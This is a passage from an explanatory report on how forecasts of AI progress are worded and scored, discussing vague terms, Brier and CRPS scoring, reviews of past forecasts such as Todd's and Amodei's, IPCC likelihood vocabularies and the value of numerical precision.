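The detailed conditions also make the old forecasts hard to judge. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median of about 20% for 2030. Some may have doubted that AI could solve such a problem in five years, and others may have expected Clay to be slow. Mayland gave 40% for 2030 but only 2% for 2027, because of the two-year wait. If the strict reading holds, his 2% will look very accurate even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026.

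### Stalls, analogues and compressed time

The OECD's four scenarios for 2030 also describe AI by the tasks it could do. They range from a stall to an acceleration, so they include the low outcome that Bouchard said was missing from LEAP. They also describe progress through historical analogues, which give readers a sense of scale without a number but leave them to guess which features apply to AI. "Like electricity" could refer to how much electricity changed daily life or to the decades it took to spread.

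LEAP also uses analogues, asking panelists to place AI's impact by 2040 on a scale from the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Institute calls this question "inherently subjective" and will never score it.

The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in spring 2026. In June, its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported that the average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Of all who answered twice, 15% raised their answer by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The June update gave no new vote shares for the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios.

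In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more mathematical definition in a pilot survey. They asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had from 2018 to 2024. The threefold cut-off for "dramatic" acceleration that Bengio and colleagues describe comes from this survey.

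Effective compute, like Anthropic's effective scaling, counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. If it normally grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, six years of growth multiply it by 9⁶, or about 531,000. To match that in two years, it would have to grow 729-fold (9³) a year.

Stating the cut-off as a compression of time helps because people with different ideas of "dramatic" can all picture six years' progress in two. METR's definition uses an imaginary panel of experts, who judge models' relative economic value, to compare models that differ greatly in ability. METR saw signs in the written answers that participants still understood the concepts differently. Its summary also used two baselines, 2018–2024 in the formal question and the three years up to GPT-5 in the introduction.

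The definition helped locate the disagreement between the experts' 20% and the superforecasters' 8%. When both groups assumed that AI would outperform people on month-long, open-ended research projects, their medians were 20.5% and 18%, so most of the gap disappeared. They still disagreed widely about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The survey had only 18 participants, so it is weak evidence about experts in general, but it suggests that people can agree about the size of an acceleration and still disagree about how much it would change the world.

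### A timeline to what?

People often ask AI experts for their "timelines", meaning when they expect some major level of AI to arrive. The answers depend heavily on the event described. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for when machines could do every *occupation*. Bouchard cites this 69-year gap as a warning about wording. The wording may not explain the whole gap, because an occupation may involve more than its tasks and the two sets of questions differed in other ways. Still, a newspaper could have reported either date as the year experts expect AI to match people.

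The table puts these dates beside two from LEAP's spring 2026 survey. Each is a median forecast.

| Event | Date | Who answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks on METR's benchmark | 2030 | LEAP experts |
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | AI researchers in 2023 |
| Most LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | LEAP experts |
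| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 | AI researchers in 2023 |

The two LEAP dates come from the same panel in the same month but are twenty years apart. Eight-hour software tasks are only one kind of work, whereas for AGI the Institute required AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If AI were slow to meet that standard in even one occupation, the AGI date could be delayed by many years.

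The earlier date already looks too late. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Reaching eight hours would take less than one and a half more doublings, or about ten months at the historical pace of one doubling every seven months.

The 2050 date is also easy to misquote because it is conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Someone who holds both median views puts the chance by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5) and reaches 50% some time between 2050 and 2065. As in the dispute over 23%, the event being forecast is a vote of the panel, but the Institute's heading reads as a forecast of AGI itself.

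A stricter condition can lead to a later forecast date even when the achievement is the same. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI system "operating independently" and a proof published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. In June 2026, the median forecast was December 2035. Alpöge's proof doesn't meet the independence condition because he guided the search. The proof by OpenAI's agents comes closer to qualifying, but a journal would still need to publish it.

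## How can a forecast made in vague words be scored?

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time, so an average above 0.25 is worse than having no opinion. (Brier's original formula adds up the gaps for both outcomes, which doubles every figure.)

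The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If you think an event has a 70% chance, your expected score is 0.21 if you say 70%, 0.25 if you exaggerate to 90% and 0.30 if you claim to be certain.

The formula requires a clear yes or no on whether the event happened, which a vague word doesn't provide. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that AI will "substantially" speed up AI research by the end of 2026, and the speed-up turns out to be 1.7x, in line with one estimate of AI's effect at Anthropic. If "substantially" means at least 1.25x, the event happened and the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it means at least 2x, the event didn't happen and the score is 0.7² = 0.49. A coin-toss forecast of 50% would score 0.25 either way, so the definition of "substantially" determines whether the forecaster did much better than a coin toss or about twice as badly.

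A few such cases can greatly change a forecaster's average score. Suppose someone makes ten forecasts at 70%, of which five clearly come true, two clearly fail and three depend on what a word meant. The average score is 0.17 if those three count as true and 0.29 if they count as false.

### Choosing the meaning afterwards

Once the result is known, the forecaster has a motive to say that "substantially" meant 1.25x, and a critic has a motive to say 2x. Neither has to be dishonest, because both readings fit ordinary English and people easily come to believe they always meant something close to what happened.

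The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run large forecasting tournaments, argues that vague forecasts can never be proven wrong. *Superforecasting*, his book with Dan Gardner, gives the example of a forecast that aliens may attack the Earth tomorrow. If they don't, the forecast isn't wrong, because "may" includes "may not". A forecaster who can't be proven wrong gets no feedback to learn from, and the audience can't find out whom to trust.

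A forecast that uses "substantially" is easier to score than one that uses "may", because people could reasonably dispute the result only if the outcome were middling. If AI made no difference to research, the forecast would clearly have failed.

A missing date can make a forecast as hard to score as a vague word can. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, reviewed early AI forecasts, including some that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon made in a talk in the 1950s. Simon said that machines' abilities would increase rapidly until "in a visible future" they could handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He set no date, so nobody could ever declare him wrong. In the same talk he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That forecast clearly failed, since no computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997. He also gave computers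 ten years to write music that critics would accept as having "considerable aesthetic value". This forecast has a deadline but doesn't specify which critics or how much value. The chess forecast was the most useful of the three to his audience, even though it is the easiest to hold against him.

### Cut-offs, ladders and distributions

The simplest fix is to set one cut-off in advance. The forecaster could give a 70% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.5x by the end of 2026, according to a named evaluator. If the speed-up is 1.7x, the score is 0.09, and nobody can dispute what "substantially" meant. The forecaster can no longer choose the meaning later, and luck matters more near the cut-off, since 1.49x would score 0.49 and 1.51x would score 0.09. A speed-up of 15x would score no better than one of 1.51x.

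One cut-off also hides a lot of what forecasters believe. Suppose Ana thinks that any speed-up between 1.2x and 2.2x is equally likely, and Ben thinks the same of any figure from 0.9x (AI slows research a little) to 2.9x. Both give a 70% chance of at least 1.5x, so both get the same score. A ladder of cut-offs, each with its own probability, separates them:

| Speed-up of at least | Happened at 1.7x? | Ana's probability | Ana's score | Ben's probability | Ben's score |
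| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25x | Yes | 95% | 0.003 | 82.5% | 0.031 |
| 1.5x | Yes | 70% | 0.090 | 70% | 0.090 |
| 2x | No | 20% | 0.040 | 45% | 0.203 |
| 2.5x | No | 0% | 0.000 | 20% | 0.040 |
| Average | | | 0.033 | | 0.091 |

The average in the bottom row is a form of the ranked probability score, though some versions add up the rows instead. Ana and Ben each have to give four probabilities, which must never rise as the cut-off rises. Their scores still depend on which cut-offs are chosen. If every cut-off had been 3x or above, both would have scored a perfect zero.

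A forecaster can avoid choosing rungs by giving a full probability distribution. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) then works like a ladder with a rung at every possible value:

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1[x ≤ y])² dy

For each possible value y, F(y) is the forecaster's probability that the result will be y or less. The term 1[x ≤ y] equals 1 if the actual result, x, was y or less, and 0 otherwise. The CRPS squares the gap between the two and adds up the squares over all values of y.

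At 1.7x, Ana scores 0.08 and Ben 0.19. These scores are in the units of the forecast, here multiples of normal speed, so they can't be compared with Brier scores. For someone who names a single number with complete confidence, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the result, so a prediction of exactly 2x would score 0.3. Ben does better than that because he admitted his uncertainty. If the speed-up had been 2.7x, Ana's confidence would have given her the worse score, 0.83 to Ben's 0.49.

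A full distribution is the most demanding option for a forecaster, who has to think about extreme outcomes and can no longer state the forecast in one sentence. Everyone also has to agree on a scale beforehand. On a linear scale, 3.4x is twice as far from 1.7x as 0.85x is, but on a logarithmic scale the two are equally far away. For most public forecasts, a ladder of three or four rungs is probably the best compromise.

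### Who decides what happened?

All these scores require an outcome, which people can also dispute. Even METR's estimate of about 2x for Anthropic allowed for 1.3x or 3x. A forecaster can name a neutral judge or panel in advance to decide the outcome, as LEAP does with its five mathematicians. The judge should rule on the evidence without knowing who made which forecast.

If a panel splits, the organisers can use either the majority verdict or the share of votes as the outcome. If three of five judges call a speed-up substantial, using the vote share makes o 0.6, and a 70% forecast scores 0.01, compared with 0.09 under majority rule. Using the vote share is gentler in borderline cases, but it changes the best answer from the probability of the event to the expected share of votes, the same distinction as in the dispute over LEAP's 23%. The organisers could also cancel disputed questions,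 but then whoever is losing has a reason to start a dispute.

Judges can agree with one another and still score the wrong claim. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) publishes a written rule with its verdicts and has two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, check the verdicts blind. It grades the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Under the Ledger's rule, Hinton was right only if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, not just outperformed them. The number of US radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023, so the verdict is "Missed", and both models agreed.

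Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists makes headcount a reasonable measure. But he forecast that AI would do *better* than radiologists, and hospitals could have kept hiring them even if it had. The Ledger also opened its entry in 2026, five years after the deadline, so Hinton had no chance to object to the rule. The two models' agreement shows that they applied the rule in the same way, but not that the rule matches what he meant.

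### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from about the previous 18 months with what had happened (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He covered superforecasters, AI experts, the general public, the leaders of AI companies and himself. He found that almost everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and experts came closer but still underestimated it. For the most part, only the company leaders overestimated it, and only slightly.

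Todd mostly avoided the problem of vague words by scoring forecasts that already had numbers:

| Forecast | Who made it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | Todd | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| An 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
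| AI used in 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 5.7% |
| $90 billion in yearly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic combined by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved maths problem, such as a Millennium problem, in about 2054 | AI researchers (median) | September 2026 |

For his own formal forecasts, he checked whether each result fell inside the interval he had given. Three did, and the other two forecasts were much too slow. This is a weaker test than the CRPS, because a forecaster can pass it by giving very wide intervals. For the company leaders, he measured delay. He thought readers who took "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

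Todd calls his 7% chance of an AI solution to a Millennium problem by December 2027 "woefully off". If the September proof counts, his forecast gets a Brier score of 0.86, close to the worst possible. But LEAP's question has the same deadline, and if LEAP applies the Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year wait, the proof won't count in time and the same 7% will score 0.005.

Other reviews partly support Todd. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also found that participants in a 2022 tournament had underestimated AI progress, with superforecasters furthest off. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close. They were almost exact on FrontierMath (a forecast of 40% against a result of 40.7%), too low on computer-use tasks (60% against 72.6%) and 20 points too low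 on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. "Almost everyone" is therefore too strong for forecasts made only a year ahead.

The misses in Todd's review also aren't independent. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, so he often forecast a value halfway between the two trends. The faster trend did continue, which probably explains much of the table. A median halfway between two possible trends can be a sensible forecast even if neither trend leads there. A full distribution with a peak at each trend's value would have shown that he took the faster one seriously.

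Progress was not faster than expected in every area. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd counts that as correct. He had written that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". That forecast contains at least four vague terms, so it is hard to say how much disruption would have made it wrong.

### A "significant chance" of AGI by 2030

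Todd's review began with his March 2025 article, which argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of falling for company hype, and he now thinks he underestimated the pace. The phrase "significant chance" can't settle that dispute, partly because the deadline hasn't passed.

The article narrows the phrase somewhat. Todd wrote that a probability below 10% seemed clearly overconfident. He put the odds at roughly 50:50 that AI would have transformative effects by around 2030 rather than slow down, though his estimate could vary between 30% and 80% depending on the day. If we treat these as probabilities of AGI, a 30% forecast scores 0.49 if AGI arrives and 0.09 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if AGI arrives and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

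"AGI" is even harder to define. Todd used it for AI that is at least as good as people at most cognitive tasks, but he also wrote that AGI was basically here already if it meant reasoning better than almost anyone can in an hour. He thought it might take much longer to get AI that could do almost all remote work more cheaply than people. Depending on how strictly they read "AGI", a judge could have scored his forecast as correct on the day he published it, or could still score it as wrong in 2030.

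Todd could check only the figures in the article. For example, he had extended past trends to project that AI would manage software tasks of about six hours by the end of 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude Opus 4.6, released in February of that year, at 12 hours. Todd judged that about three of his projections were on track and three or four were too slow, so the evidence that he underestimated progress comes from these figures.

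### Whose code, and who wrote it?

Even a forecast with a figure and a deadline can be hard to score. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he thought that in three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". People still disagree about whether this came true.

Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which suggests Anthropic's own code, but "the code" with no qualifier sounds like everyone's. He also didn't define writing. A count could include only the lines that engineers merge into a shared codebase, or also scripts that someone runs once and throws away. The verdicts depend on these choices:

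| Judge | Whose code | What counts | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, about seven months later | Anthropic's and some partner companies' | Not specified | "absolutely true", then "on many teams" |
| Redwood Research | Anthropic's | Merged lines | Probably false, at about 50% |
| Redwood Research | Anthropic's | All useful code, including one-off scripts | Possibly true |
| Claude, asked by The Information | Everyone's | Not specified | "F (Failed Prediction)" |

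Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* gives the most careful of these judgments. It based its figures partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff and read the forecast charitably, as covering only Anthropic's code. It criticised Amodei for calling the forecast "absolutely true" and for never clearly correcting himself after he added "on many teams". The Information, a technology news site, read the forecast as covering all code and had Anthropic's chatbot grade it. AI Forecast Ledger also marks the forecast "Missed".

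Amodei's forecast failed on every reading except the loosest, but how badly depends on the reading. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, so its share 14 months after the forecast could have been above or below 90%. That is compatible with Todd's rule that when company leaders say six months, it takes six to 18, but only if Amodei meant Anthropic's code. If he meant all the world's code, one company's figures can't show that he was only a little early.

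The Ledger's totals look much worse for bold forecasters. Of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026, four missed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This is consistent with Todd because the Ledger picks the loudest predictions and grades them as hits or misses. A forecast that comes true a month late counts the same as one that comes true decades late.

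Amodei's forecast also lacked a probability. Redwood Research supplied one by assuming he thought success was as likely as not by 4.5 months, the middle of his range. That implies a chance of about 65% within six months, and a Brier score of 0.42 if the forecast failed. Redwood Research also guessed that its own forecast would have beaten his by "a little over 1 bit" under a logarithmic scoring rule, where a one-bit advantage means having given twice the probability to what happened. Amodei's implied chance of a miss was 35%, so Redwood Research would have needed to put the chance of a miss at a little over 70%. But it made this estimate after the deadline, so the comparison has the same weakness as choosing a meaning for "substantially" after the result is known.

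Even if we knew that AI wrote 90% of code, we would know little about how much faster engineers work. If AI increases the total amount of code eightfold, it can account for 90% of the total while people still write 80% as much as before. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive at a 90% share, while one reader replied that they would be surprised by anything below fourfold.

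Amodei added that after a year AI may be writing "essentially all of the code". People often misquote this as something he expected. Anthropic's figure of "more than 80%", from two months after that date, doesn't show whether AI was writing essentially all of the company's code by then. The forecast can't be wrong in any case, because he said "may". He could have made the 90% forecast easy to score by giving, say, a 65% chance that AI would write at least 90% of the lines merged at Anthropic in September 2025, according to a count the company would publish.

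## Do fixed vocabularies or plain numbers make claims clearer?

Writers who don't want to give a probability sometimes compromise by keeping the words but publishing a range of probabilities for each one. Sherman Kent tried this in 1964, and the UK government's yardstick works the same way. Researchers have tested the version used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, in many countries. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, defined seven terms:

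| Term | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues called the boundaries fuzzy and preferred an exact range, such as 90–95%, when authors know enough to give one.

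IPCC authors use a separate scale for confidence, with five levels from "very low" to "very high". Confidence depends on how good the evidence is and how well the experts and studies agree. A forecaster can say with very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but might also give 50%, with low confidence, for an event that nobody has studied. Mastrandrea and colleagues told authors not to treat confidence as a probability, and not to write "about as likely as not" when they simply don't know.

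### Do people use the words as defined?

IPCC authors themselves often don't. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, asked scientists who were contributing to the reports what range of probabilities they would attach to "likely" and "very unlikely", with either high or medium confidence. An answer counted as correct if it fell inside the official range:

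| Term | Correct with "high confidence" | Correct with "medium confidence" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likely | 50% | 18% |
| Very unlikely | 42% | 20% |

This was a strict test, since someone who answered 65–85% for "likely" would have failed by one percentage point. But the scientists' ranges also moved towards 50% when the confidence was only medium, although "likely" officially means at least 66% at any level of confidence. Many of the scientists seem to have blended the likelihood and confidence scales.

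Kause and colleagues also found that 81% of physical scientists followed the guidance always or very frequently, compared with 50% of engineers. A report on AI may be written by computer scientists, economists and biologists, who could easily differ in how often they follow such guidance.

The public reads the IPCC's probability terms as much weaker than the IPCC intends. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested sentences from IPCC reports in 24 countries and 17 languages. In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the official meanings. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu is a psychologist.

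One group in this experiment could look up the terms in the IPCC's table. Another group saw the range beside each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", and its answers matched the official meanings more often than the first group's. This was true in all the languages, and for the most extreme terms the share of matching answers doubled.

Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, recommended always printing each term's numerical range and moving the boundaries to fit ordinary usage. When he and his colleagues derived new ranges from American answers, about 40% of Australian and British interpretations matched them, compared with 26% for the IPCC's ranges. However, readers would learn less about a finding that is 95% certain if "very likely" covered a wider range.

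*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) compared four ways of showing definitions of probability phrases to 924 people, using sentences from US intelligence reports. It measured how far the range each person gave for a phrase overlapped with the official one. For example, if the official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20% and a reader answers 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

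| How readers could see the definition | Average overlap |
| --- | --- |
| Not at all | 32% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% |
| By holding the mouse over the word | 40% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% |

Only about half the people with a link clicked on it, so a report that defines "likely" in an appendix does little for most of its readers. Printing the range in brackets didn't work for everyone either, since 18% of readers' best estimates still fell outside it.

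People who know a scale also don't always follow it. The decision analyst Scott Barclay described the NATO test, in which all 23 officers knew Kent's scale. Jason Cohen, in *For probabilities, use Fermi numbers, not words* (2023), counts their answers as falling outside the scale half the time. He concludes that official definitions fail even with trained people, and that writers should use a few round numbers instead. The test is weaker evidence for this than Cohen suggests, because nobody asked the officers to apply Kent's scale, and they may have doubted that intelligence articles followed it.

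In 2025 the psychologist Marie Juanchich and colleagues found that negative terms such as "unlikely" also suggest to readers that experts disagree, more than positive phrases such as "a small probability" do. A company that calls a dangerous outcome "unlikely" could therefore give the impression that its experts are divided when they all put the chance at 5%. Whether a phrase is positive or negative can also affect decisions. Wintle and colleagues describe a study in which nearly three times as many people endorsed a treatment with "some possibility" of working as one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although other people had given the two phrases the same probability.

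### The IPCC's terms in AI safety

One AI safety writer has proposed that the field adopt the IPCC's terms, especially in work for the public, because thirty years of use in a controversial subject have tested and refined them. The writer later added that authors should put the number in brackets after the term, as in "likely (75%)", rather than rely on a table.

The numbers in brackets matter more than the choice of scale, because institutions define the same words differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* presents three of these scales together, including one from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). The last row below is the US intelligence scale that Wintle and colleagues tested.

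| Institution | "Likely" | The next range up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IPCC | 66–100% | "Very likely", 90–100% |
| EFSA | 66–90% | "Very likely", 90–95% |
| NATO | 60–90% | "Highly likely", over 90% |
| US intelligence | 55–80% | "Very likely", 80–95% |

An 85% chance is "likely" on three of these scales and "very likely" on the fourth. A reader who sees "likely (85%)" doesn't need to know which scale the author used.

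The proposal's author worried that AI safety deals with more extreme probabilities than the IPCC's terms can distinguish. "Virtually certain" covers both 99% and 99.99%, though the remaining risk is 100 times greater at 99%. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers the whole range of thezvi's figures for the risk of a new kind of weapon, from one in 200,000 to one in 500. The author argued that numbers become more important at these extremes. It is also much easier to compare "one in 500" with "one in 200,000" than to compare two new adverbs.

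### Why a scale for size is harder

A table can assign numbers to probability words because every probability lies between 0 and 1, whether it concerns floods, wars or software. No such table could define "substantial" in general, because sizes have no common unit. Accuracy is measured in percentage points, speed in multiples, and risk in deaths or chances per year. Even for accuracy alone, a fixed threshold can mislead. If a committee defined a "substantial" gain as a rise of at least 20% relative to the starting value, a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% would count but a rise from 90% to 99% would not, although it removes nine tenths of the errors.

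Mastrandrea and colleagues didn't define any words for size. IPCC authors give the quantity in its own unit and use the likelihood word for the range. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) gives a typical example: greenhouse gases "likely" warmed the Earth's surface by 0.5°C to 1.3°C from 1951 to 2010. A claim about AI could follow the same pattern.

The IPCC combined the 90% intervals from two studies to get that range but called it "likely" (at least 66%), not "very likely". The weaker word makes sense because a study's interval usually leaves out some sources of error, such as a wrong assumption in the model. Dethier also shows that the IPCC uses "likely" for two kinds of statistic. Some ranges are confidence intervals, which come from a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated studies. Others come from Bayesian methods, which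 give a probability for the value itself but depend on what the researchers assumed beforehand. Estimates of AI progress mix methods in the same way, so authors should say how they got a range.

Authors often don't know enough to give a range. Mastrandrea and colleagues told them to use the most informative form that the evidence supports. The table adapts their advice to AI, with invented examples:

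| What the evidence supports | What an author could write |
| --- | --- |
| Not even the direction | "Studies disagree about whether AI speeds up this kind of work." |
| The direction only | "AI speeds up this work (high confidence), but nobody has measured by how much." |
| A rough order of magnitude | "AI makes this task about ten times faster, not two or a hundred times." |
| A range | "AI likely (at least 66%) makes this work 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast." |
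| A full distribution | "There is a 90% chance of at least 1.2x, 50% of at least 1.4x and 10% of at least 1.6x." |

The second row is an honest replacement for "AI substantially speeds up this work" when no measurement exists.

### Conventional effect sizes

Psychologists and education researchers do have a general scale for size, which they get by changing the unit. They divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary:

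d = (average with treatment − average without) / standard deviation

The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling an effect size (d) of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. He meant these as conventions for researchers with nothing better to go on, but many people now use them as definitions.

The same gain can get a different label depending on who takes part. Suppose AI help raises people's average score on a biology test by 5 points. In a mixed group whose scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, d is 0.2, a small effect. Among students with a standard deviation of 10 points, d is 0.5, and among specialists with a standard deviation of 5 points, it is 1.0, a large effect. For a gain between two AI models, it isn't clear whose variation to use, because a standard deviation across models depends on which models the researcher includes.

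Jacob Cohen's scale for comparing percentages uses a different formula but the same three cut-offs. A rise from 50% to 60% scores 0.20, which counts as small. A rise from 1% to 2% scores 0.08, well below the cut-off for small, but most people would care a great deal about that rise if it were in the chance of a catastrophe.

Some critics want each field to set its own scale. In 2020 the education researcher Matthew Kraft proposed that for programmes meant to raise pupils' test scores, a d of 0.2, which is small by the general convention, should count as large because few programmes achieve more. A scale like his is based on what is normal for the field, but it could go out of date quickly in AI, where normal progress in one year would have looked extraordinary a few years earlier.

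The closest thing to a common unit for AI progress is probably the time a gain would have taken at the earlier pace. If time horizons used to double every seven months and then grow fourfold in a year, the field has made 14 months' progress in 12. If a capability index used to rise by 8 points a year and then rises by 16, that is two years' progress in one. Readers can compare these two figures even though time horizons are measured in minutes and the index in points. They still need to know which earlier period sets the pace. The unit measures only how unusual a change is, so a month's progress in designing weapons may matter more than a year's progress in chess.

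### Are numbers falsely precise?

Many professionals object that a number implies more knowledge than anyone has. One critic, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence work, asked how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from the analyst's conviction.

If the extra detail in a probability were meaningless, removing it would do no harm to a forecaster's accuracy. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this on 888,328 forecasts about world politics by 1,832 people. They sorted the forecasts into the ranges that various vocabularies allow, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its range, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. The table shows the average increase in error:

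| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven terms, as US intelligence defines them | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three levels, as in low, medium and high | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two, as in "we judge that" or its opposite | 31.4% | 562% |

Superforecasters lost the most accuracy from rounding because they often gave extreme probabilities and were right. A forecast of 98% for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.0004. Rounding it to 83.3%, the midpoint of the top third of the scale, raises the score to 0.028, about 70 times as much. A few cases like this can dominate an average. The superforecasters' median losses were much smaller, at 1.7% for the intelligence terms and 142% for two categories.

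These results are strong evidence against coarse categories. They also give fixed vocabularies some support, because using seven well-chosen terms barely reduced the typical forecaster's accuracy. But Friedman and colleagues assumed a perfect reader who turns each word back into the midpoint of its range, and real readers rarely did that in the experiments on brackets. The forecasts were also for events only about 11 weeks away on average, and nobody knows whether the difference between 60% and 65% means anything in a forecast of AI progress ten years ahead.

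Friedman and colleagues compared each forecast with a rounded copy of itself. This is more convincing than comparing forecasters who round with forecasters who don't, because worse forecasters may simply round more. Clements (2021) pointed out this possibility in *Rounding Behaviour of Professional Macro-Forecasters*, which found that economists who rounded their probabilities more tended to be less accurate.

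Rounding errors also build up when people multiply estimates, as they often do for AI risks. In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis (2023) notes that writing 10% for a risk of 12% creates an error of one sixth in everything that depends on it. With three such factors, the product would be 42% too low. Lewis recommends giving the best estimate unrounded and saying how much it is likely to change, for example "12%, but another week of research could easily make it 5% or 25%". This deals with false precision better than "unlikely" does, because the reader learns both the estimate and how likely it is to change.

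### Overconfidence, anchoring and agreement

For *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser ran experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities became more cautious about risky actions and more willing to gather information. But those who estimated probabilities themselves were more overconfident when they used numbers, particularly if they were already poor forecasters.

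Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, later collected more than 60,000 judgments from about 1,900 officials of NATO members and partner countries. When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only about 60% of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). Such forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.33, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Friedman reports that two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' judgments. If the officials had written "very likely" instead of giving numbers, nobody could have shown that they were wrong too often.

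Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number people hear. If a senior researcher opens a meeting by saying that AI has doubled the pace of research, the others may settle near 2x even if they came in thinking 1.2x. Mastrandrea and colleagues warned IPCC authors about this and suggested that each write down an estimate before the group discusses it. The same step would have shown Kent's board that its members disagreed.

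A panel that disagrees about the size of an effect can report its range of estimates instead of settling on a loose word. If its members put a speed-up at anything from 1.2x to 5x, they may all be willing to sign a report that calls it "substantial", and that report may be more useful than none. But they could just as easily sign a report that says "our estimates ran from 1.2x to 5x, with a median of 1.8x". The members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel never have to agree, and readers learn more from the spread of their forecasts than they would from an adjective chosen as a compromise.

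Sometimes authors agree on a number but leave it out. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success. In their written advice to President Kennedy, they called this "a fair chance of success". Friedman and colleagues recount that the author of the advice had meant "not too good", while Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. The invasion failed. We can't know whether Kennedy would have cancelled it if he had read "30%", but he would have known what his advisers thought.

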